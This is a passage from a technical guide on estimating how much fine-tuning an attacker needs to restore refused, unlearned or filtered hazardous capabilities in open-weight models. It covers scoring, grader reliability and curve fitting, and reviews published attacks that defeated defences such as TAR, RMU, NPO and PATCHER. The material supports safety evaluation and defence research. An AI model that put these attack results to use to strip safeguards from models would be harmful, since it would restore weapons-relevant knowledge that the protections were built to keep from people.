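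Seemingly minor changes to the set-up had similar effects. The attacks generally became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' custom training code with a popular public library. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA largely broke TAR, as its developers had reported. But only two of the developers' 28 test attacks used LoRA, and their main table gave the average over all 28, so the most effective attacks hardly affected the headline result.

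The test format also affected the scores. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies, it scored above 45% without further training. A later version did not show this jump.

One workable plan is to try 12 combinations of settings at each budget, then repeat the best three with four more seeds each, for 24 runs per budget. If each budget is triple the last, the plan uses about as much compute as 36 runs at the largest budget. That would cost under $500 at the earlier estimate of $13 for one pass through Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry data on a 70-billion-parameter model, or a few times more with several passes per run. The evaluator then tests the winner at each budget on the untouched final set and reports that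 score.

### Performance gap recovered

Raw scores can be hard to interpret, especially on a scale that the evaluator made up. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the fine-tuned model with a stronger one:

PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W)),

where m is the score, W the weak model before fine-tuning, F the same model afterwards, and S the strong model. (F here is a model, not the effort curve.)

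On a set of harmless chemistry questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.8 out of 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6, according to Kaunismaa and colleagues' main grader. A hypothetical fine-tuned Llama that scored 1.5 would have a PGR of (1.5 − 0.8) / (2.6 − 0.8) = 0.7 / 1.8, or 39%.

The percentage depends heavily on the choice of S. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.9 on the same questions, and using it as the strong model would give the same fine-tuned Llama a PGR of only 23%. PGR can be negative, or exceed 100% if the fine-tuned model outscores the strong one. On one chemical-weapons task, Kaunismaa and colleagues measured about 180% after training Llama on a newer model's answers. They average PGR over eight tasks, so that task alone added more than 22 percentage points to the average.

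PGR is very noisy when the gap between W and S is small. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1.4 points, their difference has a standard error of about 2 points. Even if the gap were known exactly, PGR would then have a standard error of about 6 percentage points for a gap of 35 points, and 40 percentage points for a gap of 5. Łucki and colleagues focused on biology because the gap between the original and unlearned models was much smaller in cybersecurity, which made the cybersecurity results more volatile.

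W should be the non-refusing version. Otherwise, any score gained by removing refusals will be counted as recovered capability in the PGR. The evaluator should also publish the raw scores so that readers can recalculate PGR when a stronger model comes out.

### Graders and answer length

Long written answers need a grader, and the choice of grader can change the curve as much as the attack does. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared two automatic graders. The first was a rubric that counts technical keywords. The second, which they call anchored comparison, uses a language model to compare the answer with reference answers on three or four parts of the task, checking for errors as well as detail.

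The chemical-weapons experts who checked the graders judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more useful to a novice. The comparison grader agreed with the experts on 88% of pairs and the rubric on 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched them on 72%. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the rubric was not clearly better than choosing the longer answer. The rubric was worse than length at predicting how strongly the experts preferred an answer. Its rank correlation with the strength of their preferences was 0.32, compared with 0.43 for length and 0.54 for the comparison grader.

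Kaunismaa and colleagues also planted mistakes in good answers. The comparison grader lowered the score in 50.9% of cases, and the rubric did so in 10.5%. In another check, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry scored about the same on the rubric as Llama's answers and half as high as Claude's. The researchers caution that this probably exaggerates the rubric's faults, because the questions were harder for the models than the weapons tasks.

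The same fine-tuned Llama had an average PGR of 61.5% with the rubric and 38.8% with the comparison grader. An evaluator who used only the rubric would have reported a much more successful attack.

Fine-tuning often makes answers longer, which gives them more chances to include a keyword and makes them look more detailed. To control for this, Kaunismaa and colleagues added short instructions about length to the prompts, adjusted them until the average answer was near a target length, and discarded answers that were far too long or short. They did this for every model in all but one experiment. They also found that training on answers of similar length and format from other scientific fields produced much smaller gains, so style alone does not explain the improvement.

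The comparison grader still missed about half of the planted mistakes, and the expert study covered only four of the eight tasks. The grader was also less consistent when the answers were close in quality. When it repeated its comparisons, 76% of its points agreed for Llama against Claude, but only 60% for one Claude answer against another. Neighbouring budgets on an effort curve produce similar models, so the grader is least reliable when comparing them, and the evaluator should average more gradings there. Experts are too expensive to grade every run, since grading the 120 pairs cost $20,545.50, or about $171 each.

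### Faults that show in the plot

The true curve never falls, so a dip in the raw scores usually comes from poor settings or an unlucky seed at the larger budget. The evaluator should rerun both points with more seeds and, if the dip remains, try a lower learning rate at the larger budget. A plot of the best score so far hides dips, so it should also show the raw scores. Small dips may be due to chance. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack, but they used 100 questions per benchmark, so a 5-point change is within the noise.

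An early plateau can reflect a real limit on what fine-tuning adds. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' data, some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples while others were still improving at 10,000. But a plateau also appears when the attacker trains repeatedly on a small dataset, the adapter is too small, or the model's answers already contain every keyword the rubric counts. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator can change one thing at a time at the largest budget: add fresh data, switch to full fine-tuning, or use a harder test.

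A curve that stays flat near the bottom may mean that the model is broken, not that the defence worked. During Dahlgren and Muhamed's attack, a Llama model with the TAR defence averaged about 8% on hazardous biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. It was probably failing to give valid answers, and its general ability had collapsed too. Qi and colleagues got over 60% from a model with the same defence by using better settings. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distance Is Not Enough* that a collapsed model can be mistaken for a robust one, and they report general ability next to recovered knowledge. Plotting general ability on the same graph makes this failure easy to spot.

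Curves for two models may cross because one already had the capability and the other had to learn it, or because the evaluator tuned the settings on one model and reused them on the other. If the gap on either side of the crossing is smaller than the spread between seeds, the plot doesn't show which model is more dangerous at that budget. A 70-billion-parameter model uses almost nine times as much compute per token as an 8-billion-parameter one, so curves that cross when plotted against examples may not cross when plotted against FLOP. When the crossing curves are for two attacks on the same model, the attacker can choose either, so the effort curve follows whichever is higher at each budget.

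## Fitting the curve and reading costs from it

The experiments give a handful of points, each the best score found at one budget. The evaluator has to choose a curve to fit to these points to estimate the budget needed for a given score, if that budget falls between two tested ones or above the largest. The choice of curve matters little between tested budgets, because the points on either side limit the error, but an estimate above the largest budget can depend almost entirely on it.

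A convenient measure of progress is the number of points gained per doubling of the training data, S(2n) − S(n), where S(n) is the score after training on n examples. By this measure, returns diminish when each doubling adds fewer points than the one before. They do not diminish on a curve that gains 4 points from every doubling, which is a straight line when n is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On that curve, going from 10,000 to 20,000 examples adds as many points as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as many new examples.

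### Accuracy as a power of the number of examples

The simplest published form comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fitted

P = k × D^(1/b),

where P is accuracy, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, k sets the height of the curve and b sets how slowly it rises. They trained Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024 on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, multi-step questions or instruction following, and report a close fit for all of them.

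The formula can't hold for all amounts of data. If b were 4, for example, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. A model that scores 20% would rise to 23.8%, 28.3% and then 33.6% over three doublings, gaining more each time. With 625 times as much data, its predicted accuracy would reach 100%, and any more data would push the prediction above 100%. The formula also gives zero accuracy at zero examples, although most released models score above zero before any fine-tuning.

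Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. A real effort curve may therefore combine a quick early jump with a slower climb, and a single smooth formula will fit one of them badly. An evaluator who fits only the climb should read costs at small budgets directly from the measured points.

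### Formulas for loss

Most fine-tuning formulas predict loss instead of accuracy. A common one is

L(D) = A/D^β + E,

where L is the loss on fresh test examples and A, β and E are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited data. Each doubling of D divides the rest of the loss by 2^β. (The papers below reuse the same few letters for different constants.)

This formula has trouble with small datasets. At D = 0 it gives an infinite loss, but a pretrained model starts with a finite one. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fixed this with one more constant:

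L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E.

D_l represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining, B scales the part of the loss that training can remove, and β and E mean the same as before. The starting loss is now B/D_l + E. While D^β is much smaller than D_l, extra examples barely change the loss. Half the removable loss is gone when D^β equals D_l, and well beyond that point the curve follows the plain power law. With invented values of D_l = 20 and β = 0.5, the halfway point is 20² = 400 examples.

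Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters on 200 to 1.6 million examples of translation, summarisation or general instructions. Their formula had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for an older power law with the same number of constants. Their data clearly showed the slow start, which earlier researchers had mostly missed because their smallest datasets were too large to show it.

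An evaluator who stops during the slow start will see small gains and may conclude that fine-tuning does little. Lin and colleagues found that a model's results on a small subset poorly predicted its results on the full dataset, and that rankings based on small subsets could even be the reverse of those on the full dataset.

The rectified law has four constants, and Lin and colleagues fitted it to about fifteen dataset sizes per model. The seven budgets suggested earlier leave little data for checking the fit. Measuring the zero-effort score precisely with a long test helps, because the start of the curve can then be fixed at that score instead of fitted.

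### Model size and pretraining

An attacker can also choose a larger model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, combined the two choices in one formula:

L(X, D) = A/(X^α × D^β) + E.

Here X is another factor, such as the number of parameters, and α is its exponent. The loss is the same whenever X^α × D^β is the same, so a model m times larger needs m^(α/β) times fewer examples. If α equals β, doubling the model's size halves the data needed.

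Zhang and colleagues found that, with LoRA, α for model size was clearly larger than β for data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so these fits imply that a larger model would reach a given loss with less compute as well as less data. β was often much higher with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, so extra data helped more. The dataset size at which full fine-tuning overtook LoRA varied greatly between tasks.

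They also tried an additive formula, A/X^α + B/D^β + E. Under this formula, a small model's loss can't fall below A/X^α + E however much data is used, while under the multiplicative one, enough data always makes up for small size. This difference matters a great deal for judging small open-weight models, but the experiments give little basis for choosing between the formulas. On English-German translation, the average error on held-out results was 0.0048 for the multiplicative formula and 0.0079 for the additive one when X was model size. When X was the amount of pretraining data, the errors were 0.0068 and 0.0069.

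The held-out tests were also easier than they sound, because the largest held-out dataset in each experiment was only 11% to 25% bigger than the largest one used for fitting. Extrapolating from 8 billion parameters to 16 billion was a harder test, and some of those predictions missed badly, especially for adapters on English-Chinese translation. Zhang and colleagues blame the small number of model sizes and the larger model's unstable pretraining.

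An older formula puts a value on pretraining itself. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers trained some models on Python code from scratch and fine-tuned others that had already learned from English text. They fitted

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and k, α and β are constants. D_T is how many more characters of Python a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch. This is close to Henderson and colleagues' compute advantage, measured in data.

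For text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a model of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or roughly 470 times the fine-tuning data. The direct measurement was about 1,000 times, so a formula that looks excellent on logarithmic axes can still miss a particular point by a factor of two.

With ten times as much fine-tuning data, the same formula gives a multiplier of only about 70, so pretraining helps attackers with the least data most. Hernandez and colleagues restrict the law to small datasets, and they tested only Python. They also warn that training on their smallest datasets ended before the learning rate had finished warming up, which could have distorted the results at the dataset sizes an attacker with little data would use.

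*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a constant called the transfer gap. Its formula for loss is

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining, f the amount of fine-tuning data and G the gap. If G is above zero, even unlimited pretraining on general text leaves something that only task-specific data can supply. The paper concedes that other formulas might well predict the data better.

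### Why scores flatten before loss does

Loss can keep falling at a steady rate while the test score levels off. If a model gives the correct answer to every question with the same probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits and its expected score is 100 × p.

| Loss in bits | Expected score | Gain from halving the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | |
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 13 |
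| 0.125 | 92 | 8 |

Every row halves the loss, but the gains shrink because the score can't exceed 100. If E is zero and the loss follows a plain power law, each halving takes the same number of doublings of data, so the flattening comes from the test. The effect is sharper on a multiple-choice test that counts the model's most probable option as its answer, because once the correct option is the most probable, raising its probability from 60% to 99% doesn't change the score.

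Near the bottom of the scale, by contrast, the score can stay close to chance while the loss falls, because the correct option becomes steadily more probable without overtaking the wrong ones. A little more training then makes the correct option the most probable one on many questions at once.

An evaluator who sees a plateau near 100 should switch to harder questions before drawing conclusions about diminishing returns. Mistakes in the answer key can produce the same plateau at a lower score. Where reference answers exist, the evaluator can easily record the loss on them at every budget. A loss that keeps falling after the score levels off suggests that the score no longer measures the change.

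### S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve with a built-in ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after spending compute C. R₀ is the share before training, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve looks like an S when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. With B = 1, the model has made 80% of the gain at four times C_mid and 90% at nine times.

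They tested the S-curve on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same stretch predicted a ceiling of 1.0. When they excluded the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74 and the S-curve's did not change. They had searched only for S-curve ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out the worst errors in advance, but this probably made little difference because 0.645 is well inside that range.

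The fitted ceiling depends on the training method. In an earlier comparison by Khatri and colleagues, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They also found that some methods that lead at small budgets fall behind at large ones. A ceiling fitted to one attack therefore estimates only that attack's limit, which a better attacker may exceed.

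### A worked fit

Suppose the true effort curve for some model is

S(n) = 60 − 40/√(1 + n/500),

with every number invented. The model scores 20 at the start and approaches 60 but never gets there. Solving for n gives the cost to threshold:

C(p) = 500 × [(40/(60 − p))² − 1].

Reaching a score of 40 takes 1,500 examples, 50 takes 7,500, and 55 takes 31,500. Going from 40 to 50 takes 6,000 more examples, and going from 50 to 55 takes another 24,000.

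The evaluator doesn't know this formula. They measure scores at five budgets from 100 to 10,000 examples. The points look fairly straight on a logarithmic axis, so they draw a line through scores of 40 and 50. The line rises 10 points for every fivefold increase in data, or 4.3 per doubling. A colleague prefers a curve that approaches 100, because that is the highest possible score, and fits 100 − 80/(1 + n/146)^0.119.

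| Examples | True score | Straight line | Curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| 300 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| 3,000 | 44.9 | 44.3 | 44.5 |
| 10,000 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| 30,000 | 54.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| 100,000 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 63.2 |

Up to 10,000 examples, both fits stay within two points of the true curve. Even on the WMDP biology questions the standard error is 1.4 points, so no realistic test would separate the three curves in this range. But the straight line reaches a score of 60 at 37,500 examples, the colleague's curve reaches it at roughly 50,000, and the true curve never does. Scores measured in this range can't show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

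On the true curve, the gain per doubling falls from 5.2 points (1,000 to 2,000 examples) to 4.6 and then 3.6. But each measured gain has a standard error of about 2 points, so an evaluator could easily mistake this decline for noise. The evaluator would learn more from testing one more budget at 30,000 examples, where the fitted line is nearly 4 points too high, than from many repeats below 10,000.

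Something very similar happened in real training runs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus some coding problems. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps, where the two were often almost indistinguishable. They then compared the fits with scores up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the line than to the S-curve. The mixed run levelled off, and the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

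Their fitted ceilings were also unreliable. On a coding benchmark, the same scores from the mixed run gave a fitted ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted steps. For the mathematics run on that benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, although the model had scored 35.3% at step 200. Predictions were more reliable on mathematics than on coding or planning. An attacker's training data may also differ from the evaluator's test, in which case the less reliable predictions are the relevant ones.

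### Ranges for the cost of a score

A cost read from a curve needs a range, which is wider where the curve is shallower. As a rule of thumb, the error in the cost, in doublings, is the error in the score divided by the points gained per doubling of cost. If the score could be off by 2.8 points and the curve gains 5.2 points per doubling, the cost could be off by about half a doubling. Where the curve gains only 1.7 points per doubling, the same score error means the cost could be off by more than one and a half doublings, or a factor of about three.

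In the invented example, suppose the whole measured curve could be up to 2.8 points too high or too low, which is twice the standard error. A common shift is plausible because the models at every budget answer the same questions. Reading the cost formula 2.8 points below and above each target gives these ranges:

| Target score | Cost in examples | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,500 | 1,000 to 2,200 |
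| 50 | 7,500 | 4,400 to 15,000 |
| 55 | 31,500 | 13,000 to 165,000 |
| 58 | 199,500 | 34,000 to never |

The ranges extend much further above the estimate than below it. For a target of 58, the upper end is infinite, because the curve may be 2.8 points too high, which would put its true ceiling at 57.2. The estimate of about 200,000 examples for that target is therefore close to meaningless, but the lower bound of 34,000 is still useful.

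These ranges hold only if the evaluator has the right formula. With real data, the evaluator can draw a new set of test questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then rescore every model, refit the curve and read off the cost. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the costs is a reasonable range. Refitted curves that never reach the target should count as infinite costs, since discarding them would cut off the upper end of the range. Repeating the procedure with two or three formulas shows how much the answer depends on the choice of curve.

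Resampling the questions doesn't capture variation between training runs. Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times, found that the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. Three is a small number of runs for estimating a margin, and the recipe was chosen partly for its stability. Results varied far more when Qi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning attacks.

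The evaluator can also get a rougher range without a formula. If the best score is 44.9 at 3,000 examples and 51.3 at 10,000, then these attacks need between 3,000 and 10,000 examples to reach a score of 50, apart from noise in the scores. The evaluator should report this range first and the fitted estimate of 7,500 second.

### When no run reaches the target

Often the model doesn't reach the target within the evaluator's budget. Statisticians call such a result censored. If a patient is still alive when a medical study ends, for example, researchers know only that the patient survived longer than the study lasted. Likewise, if a model hasn't reached 50 after 10,000 examples, that attack needs more than 10,000. The report should give the result as "more than 10,000", because leaving it blank or calling it a failed experiment discards this lower bound.

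Censored results also distort averages. In an invented example, an attack is run with five seeds. Three reach the target at 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples, and the other two have not reached it by 10,000. Dropping those two gives an average of about 3,700. Counting them as 10,000 gives 6,200, which is still too low because both need more than 10,000. The median is 6,000 however many examples those two need, so it better summarizes a typical run. The attacker effort curve still uses the lowest figure, 2,000.

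If model A reaches the target at 3,000 fine-tuning examples and model B has not reached it by 10,000, B needs at least 3.3 times as much data under the attacks tried. If neither model reaches the target, the evaluator can't tell which needs less data to reach it.

The bound, like the measured curve, covers only the attacks the evaluator tried. The report should name these attacks next to the number, as in "more than 10,000 examples, using LoRA and full fine-tuning on randomly chosen data".

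### How far to trust an extrapolation

The broadest check on extrapolating test scores comes from pretraining. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores fell close to a straight line, as researchers often assume they will, when plotted against a standard transformation of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts general text. On the other 28, scores got worse as the models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

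The pattern also changed between studies of the same task. On the CommonsenseQA test, one study's scores rose and fell while another's followed a clean trend. The two studies used different models, test formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it.

These cases concern pretraining loss across many different models, so 39% is not the success rate for extrapolating a fine-tuning curve. Effort curves have some advantages, since they follow one model trained on relevant data and a plot of the best score so far cannot fall. But they usually have far fewer points, and an attacker can change methods partway along. Evaluators should worry most about a flat stretch followed by a jump, because they can't predict the jump from the points measured before it. The slow start that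 Lin and colleagues found is a milder version of the same problem. Lourie and colleagues conclude that each investigator has to check for a predictable trend in their own setting.

The simplest check is to leave out the largest budget, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the score at the budget left out. If a curve fitted up to 3,000 examples misses the score at 10,000 by six points, it is too unreliable to predict the score at 30,000. Passing the check is only modest support for a curve, since the straight line in the worked example would pass and still mispredict the score at the next budget.

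The tests of extrapolation described here reached at most about twice the fitted range, and even there one of Cheng and colleagues' runs followed the line while another leveled off. Real attackers differ far more in how much compute they have. Wallace and colleagues' attacker can use at least 27,000 times as many GPU-hours as Wei and colleagues', and a curve fitted at the smaller amount cannot show what happens at the larger one. Similar doubts apply to run-time compute, including OpenAI's extrapolation to 367 attempts. An evaluator who must go beyond the measured range should state how far, mark that part of the curve as a prediction, and estimate the resources needed under at least two formulas.

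## What it costs to restore refused, unlearned or filtered capabilities

A developer can try to keep a dangerous capability out of an open-weight model at three depths. Refusal training teaches the finished model to decline certain requests. Unlearning trains the finished model to lose particular knowledge. Filtering removes the relevant text from the pretraining data, so the model never learns the material. In published attacks, the training needed to undo these measures ranges from about ten examples to more than 300 million tokens. Deeper measures generally take more training to undo, but some unlearned models were easier to restore than models that merely refused.

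### Refusals

A model that refuses still has the capability, so the attacker only needs to elicit it. Researchers showed in 2023, on models that are now old, that this takes little training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that 10 harmful prompts with matching responses were enough to make a model answer harmful requests, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues also subverted safety-trained models with small fine-tuning runs. Zloczower and colleagues note in their review of this early work that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

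Such an attack needs almost no compute. Suppose each of the 10 examples has 500 tokens and the attacker makes ten passes through them on a 7-billion-parameter model (all invented figures). The run takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or five seconds on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier. Writing the examples would take much longer. This small amount of compute fits the finding in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that changing very few parameters can bring out much of a latent capability.

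In recent tests, fine-tuning still overcame ordinary safety training. In the 2026 paper on scaled-up adversarial training, researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B standard safety training and then fine-tuned all its parameters on harmful data. Afterward, 25% to 76% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the attack data and the benchmark.

### Defences under longer training

Defences against harmful fine-tuning often fail too. Zloczower and colleagues attacked defended models in 72 runs, and every run left the model more harmful than it was at release. To explain why, they reviewed fifteen defences and sorted them into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it, but is meant to wreck the model's general ability in the process.

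Some defences against harmful fine-tuning train the model to stay safe when its parameters or activations change by up to a fixed amount. Others scramble the model's current internal representation of harmful text, simulate a short attack and train against the result, or make harmful fine-tuning also reduce the model's general ability. Both kinds prepare the model for a limited attacker. After release, nothing limits how much an attacker can change the model, and one who trains it for long enough can push it beyond the changes the defence anticipated.

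This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured only how harmful and how capable the models became, not whether a model left the protected range when its defence failed. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model, so many of the defences may have done little even against a short attack.

Defences designed to make a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning often worked only partially. With one such defence, CTRAP, the attack raised Zephyr-7B's harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 but reduced its general accuracy only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker kept most of the model's ability. With Vaccine, an anchoring defence, the attack raised Llama-2-7B's harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and also increased its accuracy from 0.451 to 0.537.

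VAA, the defence that kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, also made the model much less useful to ordinary users. At release, the defended model scored 0.425 on general ability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one.

One response is to train against longer simulated attacks, but this usually takes too much compute because the defender has to simulate a new attack for every step of defence training. PATCHER, the method proposed in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, simulates one long attack and records how far each parameter moved. It then reuses this "attack vector" for many defence steps, training the model at each step to give safe answers both with and without the vector added to its parameters.

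The mathematical argument for longer simulations is a bound on σ, the relative error in the direction in which the defender adjusts the model:

σ ≤ η × [M₋ × T_real + M₊ × G × (T_real − T_sim)] + smaller terms.

Here η is the learning rate, and T_real and T_sim are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the slopes of the attacker's and the defender's losses can change, and G limits the size of the attacker's slope relative to the defender's. A longer simulation reduces T_real − T_sim and therefore the bound. But even when T_sim equals T_real, η × M₋ × T_real remains, and it grows with the length of the real attack. The bound therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who can train indefinitely. It also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation.

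PATCHER's headline results are reductions in attack success of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks, relative to the next-best method. All three figures come from attacks that used one training dataset, BeaverTails-unsafe. The researchers also tried two other datasets. A real attacker would use whichever worked best, so the table takes the highest attack success rate across the three datasets.

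| Benchmark | Ordinary safety training, % | PATCHER, % |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 76.1 | 71.4 |
| BeaverTails | 38.8 | 18.8 |
| HEx-PHI | 71.1 | 57.3 |

PATCHER still helps on every benchmark, but the gain on AdvBench almost disappears. TAR, the older defence that Qi and colleagues had already broken, did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine combinations of dataset and benchmark. The paper claims that PATCHER also withstands attacks with different numbers of steps and examples. But its main tests used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody outside the project appears to have attacked PATCHER yet.

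### Unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself, so restoring it should require teaching it to the model again. To test this, an evaluator has to distinguish recovering retained knowledge from learning it anew. If the attacker trains on the test answers, a rising score doesn't show that the model had retained anything.

Łucki and colleagues dealt with this by using very few examples, or examples from outside the hazardous topics. They attacked two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B alongside the refusal-trained version described earlier. The first was unlearned with RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text by pushing them towards a random direction, and the second with NPO, which makes the hazardous answers less probable. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

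| Protection | Score before attack, % | After 5 hazardous-topic examples, % | After 10 unrelated examples, % | Share of lost score regained with the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 80% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 92% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 66% |

The unlearned models had therefore kept most of the hazardous knowledge, as had the refusal-trained one. RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, although it was supposed to remove the knowledge more deeply. NPO held up best, but it lowered the general-knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%, whereas RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

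Some attacks needed no fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, by cancelling certain patterns in its activations while it ran. This attack would appear as zero effort on a curve that counts only training. A multiple-choice score can also recover before the model becomes useful. Adding specially optimised text before the question led the RMU model to pick many more correct options, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

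Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, restored unlearned knowledge by retraining models on related text that left out the answers. They made Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could again produce the name Hermione Granger. In a similar experiment, they retrained another model on text about some of the books by fictional authors, then tested whether it could recall the titles of the authors' other books. When the unlearning was light, these attacks recovered the missing names or titles in more than 70% of cases.

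Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. More retraining did not always improve recovery. In the fictional-author experiment, recovery success fell for every version of the model after about 40 retraining steps, so an evaluator who tested only a long run would have missed the best result.

Hu and colleagues also tested retraining on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They retrained unlearned models on general public information related to 15 WMDP questions, then tested them on 70 questions without the answer options, which made guessing harder than on a multiple-choice test. The training text contained no direct answers to the test questions. In one published example, a language-model grader scored the original model's answer 8, the unlearned model's 1 and the retrained model's 8, though one example is weak evidence about the average.

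A third safeguard is to attack a model that never learned the material. Chen and colleagues did this in August 2026 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a dataset of facts about fictional authors. They tried to make the model forget a tenth of the dataset, and trained a control model without that tenth. They then attacked every model by fine-tuning it on the whole dataset.

The paper's score, extraction strength, measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. It is close to 1 if the model needs almost none of the answer and close to 0 if it needs almost all. FRP, the paper's own unlearning method, zeroes the parameters that matter more for the material to be forgotten than for other material.

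| Attack epochs | Never taught | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Given enough epochs, the knowledge came back under all three unlearning methods. Part of the rise in scores is new learning, because the control model, which had never seen the material, also reached 0.365. But the unlearned models improved much faster. To reach a score of 0.2, the RMU model needed at most one epoch, the NPO model two and the FRP model between two and three, while the control model needed between five and ten. FRP therefore made the attacker train for longer, but not for as long as it takes to teach the material from nothing.

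These epoch counts depend on the attack's settings. With a learning rate five times higher, a single epoch took the FRP model to 0.207, about as far as three epochs had at the lower rate. FRP also damages the model more than the other methods do. Before the attack, the FRP model scored 0.405 on general ability, compared with 0.581 for RMU. This damage might explain FRP's resistance, so Chen and colleagues compared versions of FRP and RMU with similar general ability. The FRP versions still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than the RMU versions.

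Two models unlearned with the same method can also respond very differently to the same attack. Chen and colleagues attacked two RMU versions of the 1-billion-parameter model by training for one epoch on the forgotten examples alone. One reached 0.420 and the other stayed at 0.038. The second version was no more durable in general, since it rose to 0.461 when the attack data also included the rest of the dataset. An evaluator who tried only the forgotten examples would have judged it very robust.

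### Filtered documents

Filtering the pretraining data well should leave little hidden knowledge to restore. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase of training.

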